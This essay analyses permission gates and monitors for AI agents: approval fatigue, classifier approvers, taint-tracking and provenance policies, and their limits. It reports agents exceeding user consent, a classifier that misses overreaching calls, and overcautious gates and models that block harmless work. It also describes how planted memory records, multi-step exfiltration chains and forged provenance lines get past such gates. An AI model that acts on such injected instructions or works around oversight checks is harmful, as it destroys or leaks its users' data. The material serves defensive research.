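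Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. How people respond to the dangerous ones would be better evidence.

Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. The vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

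The vendor of the classifier paid for this study, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. The fall from 17 to 5 percent may also be partly because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who had clicked fastest all along. But even 17 percent is low for a safeguard that many agents rely on.

Turan argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) that a reviewer's attention is a limited budget, so a gate that asks about more actions can be less safe. Anthropic's rates can illustrate this. Suppose one gate asks rarely and passes only 60 percent of dangerous actions to the reviewer, who catches 17 percent of them. It stops about 10 percent of all dangerous actions. A second gate asks about everything, so the reviewer sees every dangerous action, but after 50 prompts catches only 5 percent. The second gate has more oversight and stops half as much.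 (Both results are poor, which is a reason not to make a tired reviewer the only protection.)

Yan compared three ways of asking users for approval. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and asked about the rest. The third group set four standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

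| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The model in the second group flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved almost half of them. An accurate filter doesn't help much if people accept the prompts it triggers.

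The standing rules did worst because they decided so little in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133. Reading private data was never part of the task, so choosing "never" for it would not have hindered the work, but only 10 of 35 people did. Yan can't explain why this group approved more often, and the comparison is imperfect because people in this group saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them. They felt as much in control as the other participants.

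The day was simulated, with no real money or messages. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, although the original sample gave a similar result.

In Yan's study, people asked to approve each action blocked about 60 percent of the unrequested ones, far more than Anthropic's testers caught. The studies differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files.

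### Four ways to ask less often

| Method | What it saves | Judgement that remains when the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Standing allow rule | Every prompt for a matching call | None, but the rule's author approved future calls unseen |
| Batching | Several prompts become one | The approver's, over a longer list |
| Risk tiers | Prompts for harmless or reversible calls | None if code assigns the tier, a model's if a model does |
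| Model-based approver | Nearly all prompts | The model's, on every call it reviews |

**Standing allow rules** are predictable, and narrow ones are worthwhile. A rule that lets the office agent delete anything in /tmp/cache removes many prompts and exposes nothing valuable. But tired users tend to write broad rules. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Nearly all the rules it describes allowed either any command or any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

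Creating such rules automatically from past approvals is also risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A permanent rule based on those approvals would keep allowing actions that the user may never have properly checked.

**Batching** replaces a series of prompts with one decision. The finance manager could review a list of twenty draft folders at once, as long as her approval applies to exactly those folders. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, so they seem to read plans more critically. But people also reject plans because they dislike the approach, so this doesn't show that they would notice one dangerous folder in a list of twenty.

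**Risk tiers** reserve attention for calls that could do lasting harm. Claude Code's auto mode has three tiers. The first, reading and searching, needs no review. The second, edits inside the project folder, needs none either, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. The third, which covers shell commands, web requests and most other calls, goes to a classifier. Code assigns each call's tier from its tool and location, so this step requires no new judgement.

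A model that assigns the tiers will put some tools in the wrong one. Yan's proxy uses a model to classify tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a category, the proxy failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent.

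**Model-based approvers** bring back fallible judgement most directly, although the model doesn't get tired. The classifier in auto mode works in two stages. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary calls and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching calls missed |
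|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the unnecessary refusals but lets more overreaching calls through. The sample has only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic found that in most of these misses the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the branch's history. The gate for the accounts avoids this problem because it checks for a token covering the exact deletion instead of interpreting what the user said.

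Results also depend heavily on the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tried auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that external testing found miss rates as high as 81 percent and that 36.8 percent of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. For most users, auto mode is probably an improvement on prompts they no longer read. Anthropic still recommends people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

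### Who writes the rules?

Fixed rules save human attention when the agent acts, but someone has to write them first. Reddy and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and the baggage gate shows how badly wrong a hand-written rule can be. Large policies also change, and each change adds work for whoever maintains the gates.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to draft rules from a policy document. Ordinary code then checks the drafts and turns the rules that pass into a gate that calls no model. The checking is essential because some of the drafts were faulty. From the clause "authenticate the user before any action", the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools needed to log the user in, so no conversation could have got past that point. Another draft would have required the user's confirmation to look up a flight's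 status, and others depended on arguments that the tools don't accept.

The code found such structural defects in 37 percent of the draft rules for the airline and 13 percent of those for a shop, and repaired or rejected those drafts. Only 10 of 79 airline drafts and 5 of 53 shop drafts survived. Defects account for fewer than half of the drafts that dropped out, so the survival rate doesn't measure the model's error rate. A larger model made some of the same mistakes.

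A rule can pass these checks and still be useless, so Yu and colleagues also replay the rules over recorded runs of an agent that had no gate. A rule that would have refused most of the calls in successful runs is faulty. During development, the replay exposed a rule that refused 95.9 percent of such calls to one tool. The replay flags rules only at 90 percent, so it did not flag a rule in the final tests that refused 83.3 percent of the calls to a rarely used tool.

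The finished airline gate reduced the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent, and the shop gate reduced it from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. Neither gate lowered the agent's task completion rate. Yu and colleagues found no significant disadvantage compared with 16 hand-written rules, but the test was too small to show that the two are equally good.

The gate's effect on legitimate work was more visible on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.5 percent to zero, but when there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8 percent of its tasks with the gate and 79.2 percent without it. That difference could be due to chance, since there were only 16 tasks. With Progent, which writes a new policy for each task, 5.6 percent of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 62.5 percent of its tasks when there was no attack.

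Some over-blocking comes from the policy itself rather than from a faulty translation, as one of the refused payments shows. The rule allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before, which stops an attacker who plants an account number in a document. But it also stopped the agent from paying a genuine bill, because the biller's account number appeared only in the bill.

Neither the structural checks nor the replay can establish that a rule has the same meaning as its policy clause. On a different set of tasks, one compiled rule was weaker than its clause and let an attack through. A person therefore still has to compare the rules with the policy, but ten rules are few enough to read carefully.

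## What can a working gate not prevent?

A working gate blocks only the actions its rules forbid, so it can still allow harmful ones. Someone may trick the agent into misusing a permission it has, or several harmless steps may add up to a result nobody would have approved. More detailed rules catch some of these cases, but the rest depend on what someone intended, which code can't check.

### The right token and the wrong folder

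Norm Hardy named this problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the billing records. Users could choose which file the compiler wrote its debugging output to, and one user chose the billing file. That user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

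The compiler ran with authority from two parties and could not specify whose authority it was using for each write. Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which would have required the user to supply a permission along with the file name. The request would then have failed, because the user had no such permission.

Authorisation tokens protect the office agent in a similar way, but they only block actions outside their scope. Suppose the finance manager wants the agent to spend an afternoon clearing out old drafts. Instead of approving each request, she approves a token for deleting anything inside /records/2025/drafts until 17:00. One folder in there, called audit, holds the only copy of the auditor's corrections. The agent consults a stored note that lists the superseded folders, including audit. The company's mail program saved that note from an outsider's email. When the agent calls `delete_directory`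 on audit, the gate allows the deletion because the agent and action match the token, the path is within its scope and the token hasn't expired.

Leong tested this situation in the sandbox with real files. In 42 trials, the harness held a token for one folder, and a genuine memory record contained a hostile instruction to delete something inside that folder. The deletion went through in 31 trials (74 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 59 to 85). Deletions that the owner had approved went through at about the same rate, 80 percent. The gate applied its policy correctly in both cases, because the policy does not consider whether anybody wanted the deletion.

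The record passed the check on incoming text because a legitimate program had signed it. A valid signature establishes which program saved the text, but not that the person who wrote it had authority to order a deletion. In a separate test with such records, four models attempted the requested call in 62 to 100 percent of trials. For two of them, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano, the gate covered the call and blocked every attempt, because the program that signed the record couldn't issue tokens.

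If the token had covered one exact request, the manager would have seen the name of the audit folder before the agent deleted it. That helps if she recognises the name, but she may be relying on the same list.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

A gate that judges each call separately can let protected data leave the company through a series of permitted calls. The office agent is allowed to read the accounts to answer staff questions, and to email suppliers. A supplier sends a document with a planted request for last year's turnover. The agent reads the document, reads the accounts, and emails the supplier a two-line summary of the figures. The gate allows all three calls because the agent may read both files, the address is permitted, and the message has no attachment.

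The bluntest remedy is to stop one session from holding both permissions. In *AgentCap*, a policy can list groups of permissions that may not be held together, and a program checks every pair before anyone uses the policy. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, the policy prohibited six of the 28 pairs, and none of the rest combined access to sensitive data with a way to contact the outside world. The program also found that nobody could use the tool for deleting a customer, because the rule on what it required conflicted with the rule on what it excluded. An office agent that needs both the accounts and the mail can't have its permissions separated this way.

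Sequences like these can be hard to recognise early. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed 483 recorded attacks from the STAC benchmark, in which a chain of individually harmless calls leads to a harmful last step. It checked them against five general rules, such as one that forbids a destructive action without earlier approval. The rules flagged the last step in 347 chains (71.8 percent), but flagged an earlier step in only 57. The 136 chains whose last step wasn't flagged ended in actions the rules didn't cover, such as changes to a spam filter or calendar.

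The 71.8 percent is less impressive than it looks because only six of the chains contained an explicit approval. In practice, the rules flagged nearly every risky type of action, whatever had come before it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the same rules fired in 70.1 percent of successful attacks and in 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

### FORGE and the history of an action

A gate can do better if it knows what an action depends on. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph. It draws an edge from each event to any later event that the first may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the edges backwards and applies rules written in Datalog, a language for deriving conclusions from recorded facts.

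An event *e* counts as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event:

Tainted(*e*) if UntrustedInput(*e*), or if DependsOn(*e*, *e′*) and Tainted(*e′*)

FORGE defines HasSecret in the same way, starting from sensitive input. The policy then refuses an action *a* when three conditions hold together:

Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*)

FORGE blocks the agent's email to the supplier, however the summary is worded, because the email depends on both the supplier's document and the accounts.

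This rule is meant to stop planted instructions. If the agent mailed out the accounts by mistake, without having read anything untrusted, the Tainted condition would not be met and the gate would let the message through. Dropping that condition would restore the cruder rule described earlier, which blocks every outside message once the agent has read private data.

The graph is also coarse, because FORGE can't detect which parts of its context a model used and so treats each output as depending on every message the model received. Once the office agent has read both the accounts and the supplier's document, the rule blocks all its external mail. The graph is more useful when several agents share a job, because an agent that received neither text, directly or through another agent, can still write to outsiders.

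In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent leaked top-secret data in all five trials when only a written warning protected it. It leaked nothing in five trials under each of three FORGE configurations, and it completed the harmless task every time. AgentDojo gives a better idea of how much the protection interferes with ordinary tasks. Palumbo and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In all three rows below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

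| FORGE policy | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Refuse consequential calls once the context contains untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Check where each call's target came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The policy in the last row lets an agent keep working after it has read something untrusted. An action must have the kind of effect the user asked for, and its target must come from the user or a trusted record. Agents complete nearly 30 points more work under this policy than under the stricter one, but still about 21 points less than with no policy.

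A policy can even address a version of the wrong-folder problem. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy finds the largest file in the file listing and compares it with the agent's choice. After the deletion, a fresh listing has a new largest file, which the agent could then delete too, so another rule refuses the call if any listing in the context has a different largest file. These rules work because code can compute which file is largest, but it can't determine which drafts are superseded unless somebody has recorded that.

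Under the policy that checks targets, the benchmark counted 43 successful attacks in 4,745 attacked runs. In 33 of them, FORGE had blocked every call the attacker wanted, but the benchmark still counted the attempt as a success. The other ten all came from an attack meant only to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. The agent can do that without calling a tool, so FORGE had no call to block.

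Without the repeated request, three more runs ended with the agent booking a hotel the attacker had chosen. The attacker's choice was in the trusted catalogue, and its dates matched the user's request. The user had also set a price limit and asked for the highest rating, but the policy had no rule for comparing hotels by price or rating. In these small confused-deputy cases, the action was permitted and the target was genuine, but the agent chose the wrong hotel.

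### Where did the payee come from?

*AgentCap* applies a similar test to individual arguments. The policy's author marks the arguments that matter, such as the recipient of a payment, and lists the sources that may justify them. The user's instruction is one such source, and certain fields that the application controls can be others. During the task, the gate records which values each source has supplied. If the agent proposes a payment to an account number that has appeared only in untrusted text, the gate refuses it. If the user also gave that number, the payment can go ahead.

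The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of planted instructions:

| Benchmark and model | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

Each figure comes from a single run of the whole benchmark. When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. These numbers are not a fair basis for ranking AgentCap against FORGE, because the set-ups must have differed. Both teams ran GPT-4o on 949 AgentDojo attacks, but with no defence the attacks succeeded 45.6 percent of the time in one study and 25.2 percent in the other.

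Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. The first only required the agent to write something, as with the recommended hotel, and no gate on tool calls can stop an attack that doesn't need one. The second used an argument that the policy's author hadn't marked, and the third used a value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. A more careful author could fix the marking and the labels.

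A check on origins also needs a reliable record of origins, and an attacker may be able to write to that record. Kekatos and colleagues built a simpler check that accepted a payee if the account data in the agent's history already listed it. They then added one line of text, resembling a genuine entry, to each run the check had flagged. The check's result reversed in 94 percent of 403 banking runs, and the result of a similar check on email recipients reversed in 99 percent of 203 runs. These were replays of recorded runs, so the reversals did not depend on deceiving a model.

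The repaired check accepted a value only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. The added line then no longer reversed any verdicts, and the check caught as many attacks as before, with no extra false alarms. It would still fail if an attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup. The weak and repaired checks gave identical results on clean data, so a company that tested only on ordinary work would have had no reason to prefer either.

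### What can a rule decide?

Kekatos and colleagues divide policies into four classes according to what the decision depends on. For the office agent, they might look like this:

| The decision depends on | Example |
|---|---|
| The current call | Never delete anything in /records/2025 |
| Data from earlier in the task | Pay only an account that a lookup has returned |
| Timing | Send the accounts only within 24 hours of the manager's consent |
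| The meaning of free text | Send nothing that would mislead a supplier |

Their example of a policy that needs earlier data compares two banking runs. Both make the same three calls, to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the lookup returns the supplier's account number and the agent pays it. In the attacked run, the agent pays a number that appeared only in an email, and nothing in the final call distinguishes this payment from the legitimate one.

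Checking earlier data helped the rule distinguish attacks from harmless runs. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2 percent of successful banking attacks but also fired in 11 of 25 harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to unknown payees caught 70.0 percent and fired in 6 of the 25, which is better but still far too many false alarms for a gate that blocks payments.

Such a rule can work very well when there is a definite event to check for. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE on a group of agents that answers questions about drug safety and must get approval before consulting a drug-label database. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and their answers were correct in all 15 trials either way.

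Rules about timing are just as exact if the log records when each event happened. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs because none of the three attack benchmarks they examined records times. In those logs, the monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours.

A gate that checks actions cannot prevent harm that lies in what the agent writes, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy. R-Judge, a set of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe, contains many such cases. The five general rules flagged 23.6 percent of its unsafe records and 16.3 percent of its safe ones, which is not much better than flagging records at random.

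Even if every fact is certain, a gate can't enforce every policy. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves which policies a gate can enforce if it decides before each irreversible action. Every violation of the policy must happen at a definite step, and the gate must be able to recognise that step from the facts it can store and check. A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets both conditions, as does a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access.

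A gate that can only allow or refuse actions cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. After the agent pays, the confirmation could still come at any later step, so the rule is never definitely broken. Refusing the payment would wrongly block an agent that was going to confirm. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but this gate cannot do that. The company could instead require confirmation before payment, which is a different policy that the gate can enforce.

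The same paper proves a limit on checking the rules themselves. If a rule language includes two counters that can go both up and down, no program can always determine whether a given set of rules would ever refuse anything. For a narrower language that includes spending caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions, a program can always determine this.

### When the judge can be wrong

Some facts that a policy needs, such as whether a message contains personal information, require a judgement. If a classifier makes that judgement, reducing misses tends to increase wrongful refusals, as with Claude Code's auto mode. *What Can Be Enforced?* uses a standard result from statistics to show that there is a best possible trade-off between these errors for a given set of information. Improving on it requires better information, because no combination of classifiers using the same information can do so.

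Because the action can't be undone, a single miss is enough to cause the harm. If the judge misses each forbidden action with probability β, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *H* forbidden actions gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^*H*

With a miss rate of 5 percent and ten forbidden actions, that is about 40 percent.

The paper tested 23 judge models on 132 short instructions, 35 of them attacks. A calibration method chose each judge's threshold to keep the share of missed attacks below a target. With a target of 5 percent, every judge's threshold blocked every instruction. With a target of 10 percent, Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of attacks but blocked 78 percent of harmless instructions. The small sample explains some of this, because a method calibrated on so few attacks has to be cautious. Calibration on ordinary data is also fragile. Adding one short phrase to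 the text the judge read, without changing the instruction, raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

Results were similar when agents ran behind such gates. One gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it stopped 78 percent of all calls, and the share of user tasks completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A lighter gate stopped 12 percent of calls and left 30 successful attacks.

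Recordings of an agent running without a gate can't establish how well a gate will work, because a refusal can change what the agent does next, as in the paired runs described earlier. A company has to test the agent with the gate in place.

### Would a better-trained model cover the rest?

A good model should probably notice much of what gets past these gates, and there is evidence that better models do. With policies that AgentCap's developers set before the tests, 5.09 percent of AgentDojo attacks got through with GPT-4o and none with GPT-5.4. The newer model presumably refused to carry out the attacks that the policies did not block, including those that needed no tool.

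But the same model without AgentCap carried out the attacker's action in a third of the attacks, so the model worked well as a second layer but poorly on its own. The zero result is also weak evidence about attackers who adapt.

A more capable model also seems to make better use of information about where an instruction came from. *What Can Be Enforced?* tested judge models on 123 pairs of calls that differed only in whether the instruction was said to come from the user or from a tool's output. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in about 97 percent of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 56 percent, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

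That ability depends on the label being right, and in the deputy trials it was misleading because the harness presented the hostile record as a verified memory. When Leong raised the limit on reply length, the number of trials with a deletion rose from 31 to 36 of 42. The whole increase came from Claude Sonnet 5, which had earlier withstood 900 queries from an automated attacker. It is hard to call this bad judgement, because the model had been told that the source of the instruction was genuine. A model can't tell from a record's text whether the record's stated authority is real, and more training won't supply that missing information.

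A model can also avoid forbidden actions because it is generally cautious, not because it can judge which actions are authorised. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview made no unauthorised deletions, but it made no authorised ones either. Eight Anthropic models made no forbidden calls in 14,613 responses to conversations that Leong had prepared. Caution could explain that result too, since there was no matching test of legitimate requests.

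The model's judgement is still useful for actions the gate permits, because it can catch problems even if nobody foresaw them and wrote a rule. For example, the model may flag that a folder called audit doesn't look like a set of old drafts, or that a hotel costs more than the user wanted to pay, and request confirmation before going further.

A working gate can't limit the damage an agent does within its permitted scope. Every action the gate permits takes effect, so the number of harmful deletions inside the scope depends only on how often the model attempts one. If an excellent model wrongly deletes a permitted folder once in every 1,000 runs, a company should expect about ten such losses in 10,000 runs, and the gate's log will list each as an authorised deletion.
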